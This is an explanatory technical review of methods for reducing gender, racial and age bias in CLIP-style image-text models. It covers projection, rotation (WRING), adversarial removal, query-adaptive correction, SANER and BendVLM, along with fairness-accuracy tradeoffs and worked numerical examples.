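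Like earlier fixed corrections, Zhang and colleagues' method barely reduced the gender skew on FACET, from 0.478 to 0.446. Han and colleagues reduced it to 0.053 by adapting the text encoder separately for each query. Their system first estimates whether a query is sensitive to bias. If it is, the system trains the encoder for a few steps with a reward for balanced results, then restores the original encoder before the next query. This targets the ranking directly, so it is more like re-ranking than removing an attribute. The method had almost no effect on age skew on FACET, which went from 0.744 to 0.742.

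### Why a new classifier may succeed

When a classifier fails on corrected embeddings, either the attribute is gone or that classifier can no longer detect it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) distinguished between these explanations in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* by training a new classifier after the adversarial training ended.

In the main experiment, a neural network was trained to classify tweets as positive or negative while an adversary was trained to predict the writer's race from the network's internal representations. Dialect served as a stand-in for race, and the data were balanced so that guessing would be right half the time. The adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, about chance. However, a new classifier with the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%, and a new classifier reached 59.7% on tweets that had played no part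 in the adversarial training. Without adversarial training the figure was 64.5%, so the method had removed some of the information but far from all of it.

The same happened with other tasks and attributes. The adversaries stayed at about 50%, but new classifiers recognised race in 63.1% of cases in a second task, gender in 58.5% and age group in 57.3%. Using five adversaries lowered the result in the main experiment from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the network could no longer learn its actual task. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that researchers cannot trust the adversary's score and should always train a separate classifier, preferably on new data.

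An adversary can fall behind because the representations keep changing during training. Suppose it has learned to predict gender from the first number in an embedding. If the next round of training moves that information to the second number, the adversary's accuracy falls to chance, even though a new classifier trained on the updated embeddings would find the information immediately.

DeAR's classifier is even easier to defeat because it never updates. Suppose one number in the embedding is +1 for women and −1 for men, and the frozen classifier is more confident the farther the number is from 0. If *R* shrinks the number to a hundredth of its value, the classifier becomes almost completely unsure. But a new classifier can still identify gender correctly every time just by multiplying the number by 100.

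This can happen with whole embeddings too. The image encoder in CLIP ends in a plain linear layer, so DeAR's correction has the form *x*′ = *Mx* + *b*, where *M* is a square matrix. If *M* has an inverse, then for any linear classifier with weights *w*,

$$w\cdot x=(M^{-1})^{T}w\cdot(x'-b)$$

A new linear classifier can therefore make exactly the same predictions from the corrected embeddings as the old one made from the originals. Nearly all square matrices have an inverse, and DeAR's loss does not require *M* to lack one. A projection, by contrast, sets a direction to exactly zero and has no inverse. Seth and colleagues support their claim of removal with heat maps and two-dimensional plots in which the groups overlap, but neither would show a very small remaining difference.

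Shrinking the difference along the gender direction can still make search fairer, because that difference then adds less to the gap in scores for a neutral caption. DeAR can therefore lower MaxSkew even when a new classifier can fully recover gender.

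## How removing one bias can strengthen another

Removing gender from a caption's embedding can strengthen its racial or age bias. *WRING Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) traces this bias amplification to the algebra of projection, which removes the part of an embedding that lies along chosen directions.

### Why the other biases grow

Suppose a developer removes gender from a caption embedding *v* and then checks the caption for age bias. Let *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> be the directions for young and old people. Gerych and colleagues define the bias as the difference between two cosine similarities:

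$$\text{bias}(v)=\cos(v,d_1)-\cos(v,d_2)$$

Let *P<sub>C</sub>v* be the part of *v* in the gender subspace, so that *v* − *P<sub>C</sub>v* remains after the correction. If the age directions are perpendicular to the gender subspace, the removed part added nothing to the products *v*·*d*<sub>1</sub> and *v*·*d*<sub>2</sub>, and both stay the same. But the arrow is now shorter, and cosine similarity divides by its length. Both similarities therefore grow by the same factor, and so does the difference between them:

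$$\text{bias}(v-P_Cv)=\frac{\|v\|}{\|v-P_Cv\|}\;\text{bias}(v)$$

For example, suppose *v* has length 1 and its part in the gender subspace has length 0.6. By Pythagoras, the rest has length 0.8, so rescaling it to length 1 turns an age bias of 0.10 into 0.10/0.8 = 0.125. The increase is much smaller when the caption contains less of the removed concept. If the removed part has length 0.3, other biases grow by about 5%.

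When the two concepts overlap, the projection also removes some of the age bias or adds to it. For vectors of length 1, the result is

$$\text{bias}(v-P_Cv)=\frac{\text{bias}(v)-(P_Cv\cdot d_1-P_Cv\cdot d_2)}{\|v-P_Cv\|}$$

If the part removed in the example favoured young people by 0.04, the age bias falls to 0.06/0.8 = 0.075. If it favoured old people by 0.04, the bias rises to 0.14/0.8 = 0.175.

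Gerych and colleagues expect most pairs of concepts to be nearly perpendicular, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost always are. The average cosine they measured was at most 0.026 between directions for gender and race, but it reached 0.231 among those for season, colour and gender in photographs of clothing.

### When the search results change

The amplification factor alone cannot change the order of search results, because shortening the caption's vector multiplies its score with every photograph by the same number. A system that uses the plain dot product, without dividing by length, doesn't change the scores in this way.

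Multiplying every score by the same factor matters if a system returns every photograph above a fixed score. Suppose the cut-off is 0.25, and a caption scores 0.22 with photographs of young people and 0.18 with photographs of old people, so the system returns none of them. Multiplying by 1.25 raises the scores to 0.275 and 0.225, and the system then returns only the photographs of young people.

It can also change a classification, which compares several captions for one photograph. Suppose a photograph scores 0.20 with "a photo of a doctor" and 0.21 with "a photo of a nurse", and the correction removes a part of length 0.6 from the doctor caption but only 0.3 from the nurse caption. If the photograph has no component in the removed subspace, its scores become 0.25 and 0.22, and the label changes to "doctor". Even when all captions grow by the same factor, the model becomes more confident.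 In the earlier example with people in scrubs, multiplying all scores by 1.25 would raise the odds for "nurse" from 20 to 1 to about 43 to 1.

Search results can change for a different reason, which has nothing to do with the arrow's length. Once one bias is gone, the remaining ones decide more of the order. Suppose a neutral caption scores 0.04 higher with men than with women and 0.02 higher with young people than with old people, and the photographs are otherwise alike:

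| Photograph | Score before correction | Score without the gender part |
|---|---|---|
| Young man | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Old man | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Young woman | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Old woman | 0.17 | 0.19 |

In a collection with equal numbers of young men, older men, young women and older women, the top half of the results originally contains only men, half of them young. After the correction, it contains only young people, half of them men. MaxSkew for gender falls from 0.69 to 0, and MaxSkew for age rises from 0 to 0.69, although the age gap in the scores is 0.02 both before and after the correction. The stronger gender bias had hidden the age bias, so any correction that removed the gender bias would reveal it, whether or not it used projection.

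### Rotation instead of removal

Gerych and colleagues propose a method called WRING (Weighted Rotational DebiasING), which keeps the caption's length the same. It takes out the part in the gender subspace and puts back an equally long part that favours neither group:

$$v_{\text{WRING}}=v-P_Cv+\|P_Cv\|\,w$$

The vector *w* has length 1, lies in the gender subspace and has the same cosine similarity with each group's direction. If the group directions are the columns of a matrix *A*, then *w* is *A*(*A*<sup>T</sup>*A*)<sup>−1</sup>**1** scaled to length 1, where **1** is a column of ones. For two groups whose directions are equally long, *w* points halfway between them. In the earlier example, the method would add back a component of length 0.6 along *w*, restoring the total length to 1 and leaving the age bias at 0.10.

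The experiments covered faces from FairFace and CelebA, dogs of different breeds in different landscapes, and clothing. In each test, Gerych and colleagues corrected one attribute, such as gender, and measured the bias in another, such as race, among the top results. They defined bias as the largest difference between a group's share of those results and its share of the collection. The table shows averages for three versions of CLIP, with group directions calculated from photographs.

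| Model | Corrected attribute: before | Projection | WRING | Change in the other attribute's bias: projection | WRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.048 | +26.7% | +0.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.135 | 0.047 | 0.045 | +20.8% | −1.5% |
| ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.044 | +5.3% | +1.6% |

Both methods removed about 70% of the bias they targeted, but on the two original CLIP models, projection raised the bias it didn't target much more than the other method did. Projection's effect varied widely between tests, with standard deviations of 16 to 21 percentage points, so on the third model it must often have lowered the untargeted bias. The paper's main charts don't show this because they plot increases and decreases alike as change.

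The results also depend on how the developer finds the group directions. With directions calculated from captions, neither method changed the other bias by more than 1% on average, but neither reduced the targeted bias much. With ViT-B/32, the targeted bias rose from 0.135 to 0.161 after projection and to 0.158 after WRING.

### Why rotation did better

The amplification factor cannot explain these results if only the caption is edited, since the tests measured rankings and the factor doesn't change rankings. The score of a photograph *u* after WRING, before dividing by lengths, is

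$$v_{\text{WRING}}\cdot u=(v-P_Cv)\cdot u+\|P_Cv\|\,(w\cdot u)$$

The first term on the right is the score that projection uses. If every photograph had the same cosine similarity with *w*, the two methods would rank them identically. So rotation can do better only because photographs differ in this similarity.

For gender, *w* lies between the average photograph of a woman and the average photograph of a man, so it represents roughly what all the faces have in common. Projecting out both averages deletes this shared part from the caption along with the difference between women and men, while WRING keeps the shared part. This probably explains much of WRING's advantage. But removing only the difference between the two averages, as in the earlier example with two coordinates, would be simpler and would also keep the shared part. Gerych and colleagues did not test that version, so their experiments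 don't show that rotation is necessary.

The shared part is also a reason to doubt that the concepts were nearly perpendicular. The average woman's face and the average Indian person's face have much in common, so their embeddings should be far from perpendicular. For directions based on captions, Gerych and colleagues removed what the groups share by subtracting the embeddings of neutral captions. They describe no such step for directions based on photographs, which produced the amplification.

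WRING also had side effects. In one test, the models classified hair colour in CelebA after a correction for gender. FairerCLIP, which trains new functions on top of both encoders, was another comparison.

| Correction for gender | Worst-group accuracy, gender | Accuracy gap: gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 17.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Projection | 78.9% | 11.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
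| WRING | 80.6% | 9.2 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.8% | 11.7 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 13.5 |

All three methods helped the worst-performing gender group but widened the gaps for age, skin tone and nose shape. FairerCLIP helped that group the most and also did the most harm on the other attributes. WRING is meant to leave other attributes alone, but it widened the skin tone gap more than projection did.

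The paper's conclusion that WRING consistently maintains accuracy is also too strong. When the third model searched for tops among the clothing photographs, its accuracy was 81.3% without a correction, 77.1% after projecting out colour and 63.2% after rotating it.

Other methods also replace what projection removes. Zhao and colleagues add neutral values, but these don't preserve an embedding's length. *IsoAct* (2026) extends the idea behind WRING to curved embedding spaces, where straight-line projection doesn't fit the geometry.

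### Two shortcuts in one picture

Projection can work well against a bias that someone has already identified. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which presents a system for finding unexpected associations, turned a random half of a set of television photographs black and white. CLIP then returned too few of the black-and-white pictures in its top 20 results for "expensive". Removing the black-and-white direction from the query brought their share back to about half. The test did not measure whether any other bias had grown.

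Debiasing is harder when a picture has two misleading features and the developer knows of only one. Zhiheng Li and colleagues created the UrbanCars dataset in 2023 to study this problem. They found that training methods designed to reduce a model's reliance on one misleading feature, or shortcut, could increase its reliance on another. They named this the whac-a-mole dilemma, after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

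In UrbanCars, a classifier must tell city cars from country cars. About 95% of the city cars in the training pictures have a city background, and about 95% have a city object, such as a fire hydrant, next to them. Country cars usually appear in the countryside, near something like a cow. A classifier can therefore score well in training by using the background or the object instead of the car. The hardest test pictures reverse both shortcuts, for example with a city car in a field next to a cow.

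Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, used this dataset to test corrections of a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14. They applied each correction to the image embeddings and trained a linear classifier on the result. One correction, PRISM, first asks a language model what might mislead a classifier for the given categories. The language model then writes scene descriptions in which the category and the misleading attribute vary independently. PRISM uses the embeddings of these descriptions to learn a projection that makes two embeddings similar if their descriptions differ only in the attribute.

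The table shows overall accuracy and the accuracy in the worst group when the background, the object or both were untypical for the car.

| Correction | Overall | Untypical background | Untypical object | Both untypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.18% | 68.55% | 65.32% | 38.71% |
| PRISM | 61.49% | 32.30% | 33.10% | 3.23% |
| PRISM, told the true shortcuts | 67.94% | 49.20% | 45.20% | 17.74% |
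| Mertia and colleagues' method | 90.59% | 85.22% | 83.60% | 81.18% |

Guessing between two categories would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 3.23% means the classifier almost always chose the wrong category when both shortcuts pointed to it. The fractions in the last column are consistent with a group of only 62 pictures, of which the classifier got 24 right without a correction and 2 right after PRISM. Even for such a small group, that difference is far too large to be due to chance.

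Part of the problem was that the language model had to infer the shortcuts from the category names. The background was easy to infer, but nothing in the names suggests the objects that Li and colleagues had pasted into the pictures. Mertia and colleagues therefore gave PRISM expert-written descriptions covering all eight combinations of car, background and object. This raised worst-group accuracy to 17.74%, still less than half the figure without any correction. PRISM-mini, a simpler version that directly projects out the attribute directions, improved from 11.29% to 20.97% with the same descriptions.

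### Why knowing the shortcuts was not enough

Mertia and colleagues suggest that the two shortcuts overlap in the embedding space. The cosine similarity between the caption directions for background and object was 0.58, much higher than the values Gerych and colleagues reported for gender and race. This makes sense because both directions represent a difference between city and countryside. Removing only the background direction would leave the object direction with about 81% of its length, and the classifier could rely on what remained instead.

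This explains how PRISM could fail when it targeted only one shortcut. It is less convincing for the version that targeted both, because projecting out two directions together removes both completely, however much they overlap. Two other causes are plausible. The shortcuts' directions may differ between the photographs and the captions, leaving traces of both. The projection may also remove information about the cars, since "city car" and "country car" differ in the same words as the backgrounds. The fall in overall accuracy from 81.18% to 67.94% supports this second explanation, which Mertia and colleagues also mention.

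Training the classifier after the correction makes either problem worse. If the embeddings contain less information about the car and some trace of the shortcuts, the classifier will rely on the trace, because it predicts the right answer in 95% of the training pictures. The correction helped when no classifier was trained, which fits this explanation. When CLIP only compared each picture with captions for the two categories, its worst-group accuracy was 0% without a correction, 1.61% with PRISM and 30.65% with PRISM given the true shortcuts. Overall accuracy reached only 59.48%.

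PRISM also raised worst-group accuracy on some datasets with one shortcut. With a trained classifier, it rose from 70.42% to 81.69% on a test of recognising actions in unusual places, and from 78.00% to 83.20% on a test of judging age from faces. But on Waterbirds, which also has just one shortcut, it fell from 73.67% to 64.79%, so such a correction can reduce worst-group accuracy even without a second shortcut.

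### A correction without named shortcuts

The method that reached 81.18% in the worst group needs the category of each training picture but no information about backgrounds or objects. Mertia and colleagues noticed that CLIP places pictures from different categories unusually close together when they share a shortcut. Pairs of pictures with the same kind of car and the same kind of background had an average similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowered it to 0.589, and changing only the car lowered it to 0.584, so the background mattered almost as much as the car.

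The method first searches all 16 million pairs of pictures from different categories and keeps the 986 most similar. Of these, 94.8% shared at least one shortcut, compared with 18.1% of all 16 million. The method then learns a single matrix that pushes the pictures in each of these pairs apart and pulls together dissimilar pictures of the same category. Both steps are necessary. In one experiment, worst-group accuracy was 83.87% with both, 48.39% with only the pushing and 6.45% with only the pulling.

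The matrix also helped other frozen image encoders. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.90% to 87.10% with SigLIP, and from 80.65% to 83.87% with DINOv3, a model trained without captions. The gain was smallest where the original embeddings were already good.

The method is seriously limited for social bias in image search because it needs a correct category for every training picture, and no one can say which photographs show "a smart person". It also assumes that each shortcut is common in one category and rare in the other, and the researchers had to choose its thresholds separately for each dataset.

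### Race after a correction for gender

In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in social attributes. Their taxonomy, SO-B-IT (Social Bias Implications Taxonomy), sorts 374 words into categories such as appearance, behaviour, crime, religion and occupation. They took words from earlier studies and added about 40% of those suggested by the language model GPT-3.5. The list includes "ambitious", "homeless", "terrorist" and "geologist".

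For each word, they wrote a caption such as "a photo of an ambitious person" and retrieved the 100 best-matching faces from FairFace. They used normalised entropy to measure how evenly the results were spread across groups. It is 1 if all groups appear equally often and 0 if all the faces belong to one group. To measure each group's association with a caption, they took the group's average similarity to the caption, subtracted everyone else's average, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores.

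A comparison of four CLIP models included one that Berg and colleagues had corrected for gender bias with learned tokens. This model had the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias. In OpenAI's original model, East Asian people were more strongly associated with "ambitious" and "rich" than white people were. In the corrected model, the association with white people was much stronger, while Southeast Asian people of both genders had weaker associations with these words. The corrected model also had a wider gap between Middle Eastern men and Middle Eastern women for "terrorist". The gender gap narrowed most clearly for white people.

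Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that correcting one attribute can significantly increase bias in another. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the original model was a ViT-B/32 and the corrected one was a ViT-B/16. Berg and colleagues found that these versions differ even without correction, with a gender MaxSkew of 0.185 for ViT-B/32 and 0.233 for ViT-B/16. Some or all of the racial differences could therefore come from the change of model rather than the correction.

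### How racial skew could fall and racial associations grow

In contrast, Berg and colleagues found that their correction for gender also reduced racial skew. Their design was better because it compared the same ViT-B/16 before and after the correction, although worse matching may explain part of the reduction. Their measure of the whole ranking also improved by 45% for race.

Both findings may be correct, because the studies looked at very different parts of the ranking. Berg and colleagues examined the top 1,000 of about 11,000 faces (roughly 9%), while Hamidieh and colleagues examined the top 100 of about 87,000 (roughly 0.1%). A correction could make the larger group of results more even and still leave one race dominant at the top.

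The two studies also used different captions. Berg and colleagues tested 33 adjectives, such as "clever", "rich" and "dishonest". In the larger audit, racial bias was most prominent for words about religion, politics and education, and most of those words have no counterpart among the 33 adjectives.

Average skew can also fall while a particular association grows. Suppose the largest group in the top results for "rich" is East Asian people, at 40%, before a correction and white people, at 30%, afterwards. With seven equally large groups, MaxSkew falls from ln(0.40 × 7) = 1.03 to ln(0.30 × 7) = 0.74. The results are more even overall, but white people may appear far more often than before.

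Correcting a model for gender bias can reduce crime-related labels overall but leave racial differences in place. Berg and colleagues had the same model classify faces into groups of people, animals and crime-related categories such as "thief", with and without the correction. The correction lowered the share of white faces labelled as criminals from 26.9% to 14.9%, and the share of Black faces from 3.0% to 1.7%. The rates fell for all seven racial groups, but white faces still received these labels about nine times as often as Black faces. The share of faces labelled as animals rose from 0.2% to 0.8% for both Black and white people.

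## Why a model that ranks matches keeps some preferences

Some group differences survive even a correction that works as intended. One possible reason is that a model cannot match images with texts without them. The argument has three premises:

1. A useful model must score some image-text pairs above others. If every pair had the same score, no group would have an advantage, but nobody could search with the model.
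2. Some captions legitimately concern a group. "A photo of a woman" names one, and "19th century dockworker" describes a job that mostly men did.
3. Features that a caption asks for, such as clothing or a workplace, are more common in some groups than in others.

Removing every group-related difference from the scores therefore also removes some of the model's ability to match images with text. This doesn't imply that the prompt "a photo of a smart person" must favour men.

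### How small a gap decides the order

The opening illustration in Seth and colleagues' paper on DeAR shows four scores for "photo of a doctor", with and without their correction, all between 0.237 and 0.244. A gap of 0.004, such as the one between 0.237 and 0.241, is enough to rank one photograph above another. With a scale factor of 100, that gap corresponds to odds of only e<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 1.5 to 1, but a ranked list doesn't show how close the scores were.

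Such a gap has a large effect when it separates whole groups. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of women and men, and each group's scores for a caption follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. If men score 0.004 higher on average, they make up about 75% of the top 1% of results.

### Preferences between images and preferences between groups

The main objection to the argument is that ranking requires preferences between images but not between groups. For example, we could replace each photograph's score for "a photo of a smart person" with its percentile within its own group. The best-matching tenth of the women would then rank level with the best-matching tenth of the men. Every cut-off would admit the same share of both groups, and the order within each group would stay the same. This method gives a neutral ranking for any caption.

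CLIP cannot by itself rank people by their percentile within their group, because a CLIP score depends only on two embeddings and a percentile also depends on the person's group and the rest of the collection. A correction can more easily equalise the groups' average scores. For one caption and two groups, this means satisfying a single equation, and the caption's embedding has at least 512 numbers to adjust.

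As explained in the section on linear erasure, groups with equal average scores can still have unequal shares of the top ranks. For example, two equally large groups could both have bell-shaped score distributions with an average of 0, but a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 1.2 in the second.

| Cut-off | First group above it | Second group above it | Second group's share of the results |
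|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 20.2% | 56% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.8% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 82% |

The two groups have the same average, but the second group makes up most of the best matches and most of the worst. Its share of the best matches grows as the cut-off rises. This could happen if the second group's photographs show a wider range of settings.

A small remaining skew can be due to chance, because even a ranking without any preferences would rarely have a MaxSkew of exactly 0. For 100 photographs drawn at random from a large collection with equal numbers of women and men, MaxSkew would average about 0.075. For 1,000 photographs, it would average about 0.025.

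### Captions that concern a group

The premise about legitimate captions is true of "a photo of a woman", and image generation shows what happens when a correction ignores it. Hirota and colleagues replaced the text encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 with corrected versions. They generated 100 images for each prompt, such as "A photo of a female doctor", and human annotators labelled the apparent gender.

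The original generator always produced the requested gender. After Chuang and colleagues' caption projection, it did so for only 58% of the images meant to show women and 79% of those meant to show men. The projection had little benefit for prompts that named only an occupation, where the average gender imbalance fell from 0.51 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 (equal numbers of men and women) to 0.71 (a single gender).

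The phrase "19th century dockworker" is harder to classify because it doesn't mention gender. In an archive of historical photographs, a search for it would return mostly men even if gender had no effect on the scores, because most of the people in matching pictures are men. The model would need a preference for docks, cargo and old clothing, but not for men. An image generator has no archive to search and must give each worker a gender. If it had no association between this job and men, its pictures would be balanced but historically inaccurate.

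### Features that differ between groups

A difference in average scores can combine a legitimate part with an unwanted one. Suppose 80% of the women in a collection wear scrubs, compared with 40% of the men, and the average scores for "a photo of a nurse" are as follows:

| | In scrubs | In other clothes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Men | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Women score 0.05 higher than men on average, but only 0.01 higher than men in the same clothes. The other 0.04 arises because a larger share of the women wear scrubs. If a correction closed the whole gap by adding 0.05 to every man's score, men in scrubs would score 0.31 and rank well ahead of women in scrubs, who score 0.27. Removing only the 0.01 would keep the clothing information and treat similar photographs alike.

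Whether a feature is relevant depends on the caption. Scrubs are reasonable evidence that someone is a nurse, but no visible feature is evidence that good for someone being smart. If a suit raises the score for "a photo of a smart person", a developer can remove that effect without making any correct answer wrong.

### The cost of equal shares

When a task does have correct answers, equal shares can force errors. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on them. It applies to demographic parity, the requirement that a classifier select the same share of each group. If *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> are the shares of the two groups that truly belong in the category, then

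$$\text{error}_0+\text{error}_1\ \ge\ |p_0-p_1|$$

For example, suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women in a collection are doctors, and a classifier must label the same share *s* of each group as doctors. Every missing or surplus label is a mistake, so the error rate is at least the difference between *s* and 60% for men, and between *s* and 40% for women. For any *s*, these differences add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

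At *s* = 50%, even the best possible classifier misses 10 of every 100 men and mislabels 10 of every 100 women. At *s* = 60%, it can label every man correctly, but then it mislabels 20 of every 100 women. If women make up only 5% of the collection, the overall error rate in the second case is 1%, so average accuracy would barely reflect the errors on women.

Allowing the two selected shares to differ lowers the bound by the allowed difference. If they may differ by 5 percentage points, the errors must add up to at least 0.15. The bound is zero if both groups contain the same share of doctors.

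Whether fairness rules out a perfect classifier also depends on the definition of fairness. *Accuracy parity* requires equal error rates instead of equal shares, and *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that this definition allows a perfect classifier. In the example, a perfect classifier would label 60% of the men and 40% of the women as doctors and make no errors in either group.

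The bound constrains search less than classification. Suppose a collection contains photographs of 100 men and 100 women, 100 of these 200 people are doctors, and a search for doctors shows 20 results. The search can show 10 male and 10 female doctors without including a wrong photograph. It leaves out the other 80 doctors, but any list of 20 would leave out at least that many. For "a photo of a smart person", the bound doesn't apply, because there is no true share of smart people to compare with the results.

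### Over-debiasing

Existing corrections often lose more accuracy than these limits require. Zhang and colleagues call this over-debiasing and measure it with a score named ABLE (Alignment and Bias Level Evaluation):

$$\text{ABLE}=\frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{accuracy}}+\dfrac{1}{e^{-\text{MaxSkew}}}}$$

ABLE is the harmonic mean of two components, so it is low whenever either is low. The first is accuracy, the share of ImageNet pictures that the model classifies correctly. The second, e<sup>−MaxSkew</sup>, is the desired share of the most over-represented group divided by its actual share. If men should hold 50 of 100 places but hold 70, it is 0.71. A model that gave every image-text pair the same score would be perfectly fair but have an ABLE near zero.

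The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for gender. The corrections that use photographs were fitted and tested on FairFace. The joint correction is their own method, which edits both images and captions.

| Model | Correction | MaxSkew@1000 | ImageNet accuracy | ABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 0.218 | 68.3% | 73.9% |
| | CLIP-clip | 0.103 | 68.0% | 77.6% |
| | Caption projection | 0.161 | 65.1% | 73.8% |
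| | Joint correction | 0.080 | 68.1% | 78.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | None | 0.138 | 63.4% | 73.4% |
| | CLIP-clip | 0.107 | 59.6% | 71.7% |
| | Caption projection | 0.094 | 60.4% | 72.6% |
| | Joint correction | 0.090 | 62.5% | 74.2% |

On ViT-B/32, CLIP-clip and the caption projection reduced the skew but lowered ABLE because they lost too much accuracy. The joint correction had the highest ABLE on both models. Its paper reports a loss of under one point in classification and caption search, but on ViT-B/16 the share of Flickr captions for which the model ranked the correct photograph in the top five fell 1.2 points, from 85.5% to 84.3%.

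ABLE also has weaknesses. With two equal groups, its fairness component cannot fall below 0.5, so a search that returned only men would still score about 58% at ViT-B/16's original accuracy. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model recognizes people. A correction could make "a photo of a man" much harder to find, as DeAR by Seth and colleagues did for the category "man", yet barely change the model's ABLE.

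Zhang and colleagues blame this loss on correcting only one side of the image-text comparison. CLIP-clip edits both sides but deletes the same coordinates from each, even though the two sides have different biases.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The researchers who proposed it found that aligning the two biases made little difference for gender. Most of the reduction in skew came from a different step, which takes captions that differ only in gender, such as "a photo of a male dancer" and "a photo of a female dancer", and trains their corrected versions to match the same images. Without that step, MaxSkew fell only to 0.167. SANER is another counterexample, since it edits only captions, yet Hirota and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.2 points, from 65.4% to 65.2%.

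A simpler explanation is that many methods correct captions that don't need correcting. "A photo of a goldfish" has no gender bias to remove, but a fixed projection changes its embedding anyway. Han and colleagues tested this with their method for adapting the model to each query. Applying the age correction to every query gave a MaxSkew of 0.149 on UTKFace and an ImageNet accuracy of 54.0%. Applying it only to queries that seemed sensitive to bias left the skew almost the same, at 0.151, but raised accuracy to 70.4%.

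Adapting the model only to match images and texts better also raised accuracy to 70.4%, but age skew rose from 0.421 to 0.604. Better matching can therefore strengthen a preference for one group.

### Correcting only neutral captions

Hirota and colleagues designed SANER to leave captions alone if they name a group. Its small network processes every caption, with no filter, and learns in training which ones to change. The loss neutralises captions with "person" but also penalises changes to original captions such as "A woman is eating salad", so the network learns to preserve gender where the text specifies it.

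This worked in the image generator. With SANER, Stable Diffusion produced the requested gender every time, and the imbalance for neutral occupation prompts fell from 0.51 to 0.39. The split was still roughly 78 to 22, compared with 86 to 14 before the correction.

SANER also left substantial skew in search. On FairFace, it lowered racial MaxSkew for occupations from 0.574 to 0.457, while the caption projection raised it to 0.753. Age skew for occupations fell only from 1.211 to 1.126. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that bias remains and suggest correcting the image encoder as well.

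*Freeze and Reveal* (2025) supports that suggestion. Using several debiasing methods, it found that CLIP's image encoder is more biased than its text encoder. But editing a caption can offset a bias in the photographs if the edit takes the photographs into account. SANER makes a caption equally similar to two other captions, which doesn't ensure that it is equally similar to photographs of women and men.

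The method also can't detect a group that a caption only implies. "19th century dockworker" contains no word for men, so SANER would treat it the same way as "a photo of a smart person".

### Deciding query by query

Han and colleagues' system tests whether a text query is sensitive to bias by finding the best-matching photograph and comparing its score for the query against its average score for captions that name groups. If the query score is less than 0.02 above that average, the system treats the match as a possible result of group associations and adds a reward for balanced results.

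Suppose the best photograph for "a photo of a smart person" scores 0.25 with the query and 0.24 on average with the group captions. The gap is 0.01, so the system corrects the query. A picture of a goldfish might score 0.30 with its own caption and 0.15 with the group captions, and the system would leave that query unchanged because the gap is 0.15.

This rule largely avoids the conflict between fairness and general usefulness. It switched the correction on for 99.9% of the queries on UTKFace and 99.8% on FACET, but for only 0.1% on ImageNet. Those tests show that it can separate people from objects, but not that it can separate neutral captions from captions that legitimately name a group. "A photo of a woman" closely resembles the group captions, so the gap could easily be below 0.02, and the system would try to balance the results by gender.

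The system also made the opposite mistake on FACET, where it sometimes failed to correct a sensitive query because objects and scenery dominated the best-matching photograph.

The system temporarily retrains an encoder for each query, so the model is no longer frozen. On one graphics processor, this increased the time per query from 4.5 milliseconds to 111 without the fairness reward and 467 with it. Part of the accuracy gain came from using a larger CLIP model to score the matches during adaptation. ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.4% with the larger scoring model, but only to 68.7% with one of its own size.

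### Comparing nurses with nurses

In *BendVLM* (2024), Gerych, Zhang and colleagues address the problem that relevant features differ between groups. They call a caption *class conditionally fair* if, among the photographs relevant to it, each group has the same average similarity to the caption. For "a picture of a nurse", female and male nurses should have the same average score, whether or not women in general score higher than men.

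The method, BendVLM, corrects one caption at a time in two steps. A language model first writes versions such as "a picture of a male nurse" and "a picture of a female nurse". The method removes the directions in which these differ from the original caption, along with general directions for women and men. It then selects, from a labelled reference collection, the 100 photographs of women and the 100 of men that best match the caption. If *δ* is the difference between the average embeddings of these two sets, their solution simplifies to

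$$z^*=z-\frac{z\cdot\delta}{\delta\cdot\delta}\,\delta$$

scaled to length 1, where *z* is the embedding after the first step. This is an ordinary projection, but *δ* is different for every caption. The direction that separates male from female nurses need not be the one that separates baby boys from baby girls.

They tested the method with negative words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist". The table gives MaxSkew for ViT-B/16 among 500 retrieved photographs, with each group's share of the collection as the target.

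| Photographs and attribute | Uncorrected | Caption projection | Projection with calibration | BendVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, gender | 0.338 | 0.520 | 0.606 | 0.080 |
| FairFace, race | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.797 | 0.553 |
| UTKFace, gender | 0.308 | 0.384 | 0.447 | 0.097 |
| UTKFace, race | 0.451 | 0.525 | 0.526 | 0.371 |
| CelebA, gender | 0.749 | 0.284 | 0.296 | 0.139 |

BendVLM did best in every row, whereas both older methods made gender skew worse on two of the three collections. But BendVLM had an advantage because its reference photographs came from the same collection as the test photographs. Other corrections fitted to one collection often worked less well on another, and this experiment doesn't test whether BendVLM has the same problem.

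The method equalises average scores, so a group with more widely spread scores can still dominate the top results. It also has no true labels for nurses in the reference collection, so it relies on CLIP's own ranking to find them. If CLIP ranks some male nurses below other men in white coats, the comparison set will contain the wrong people.

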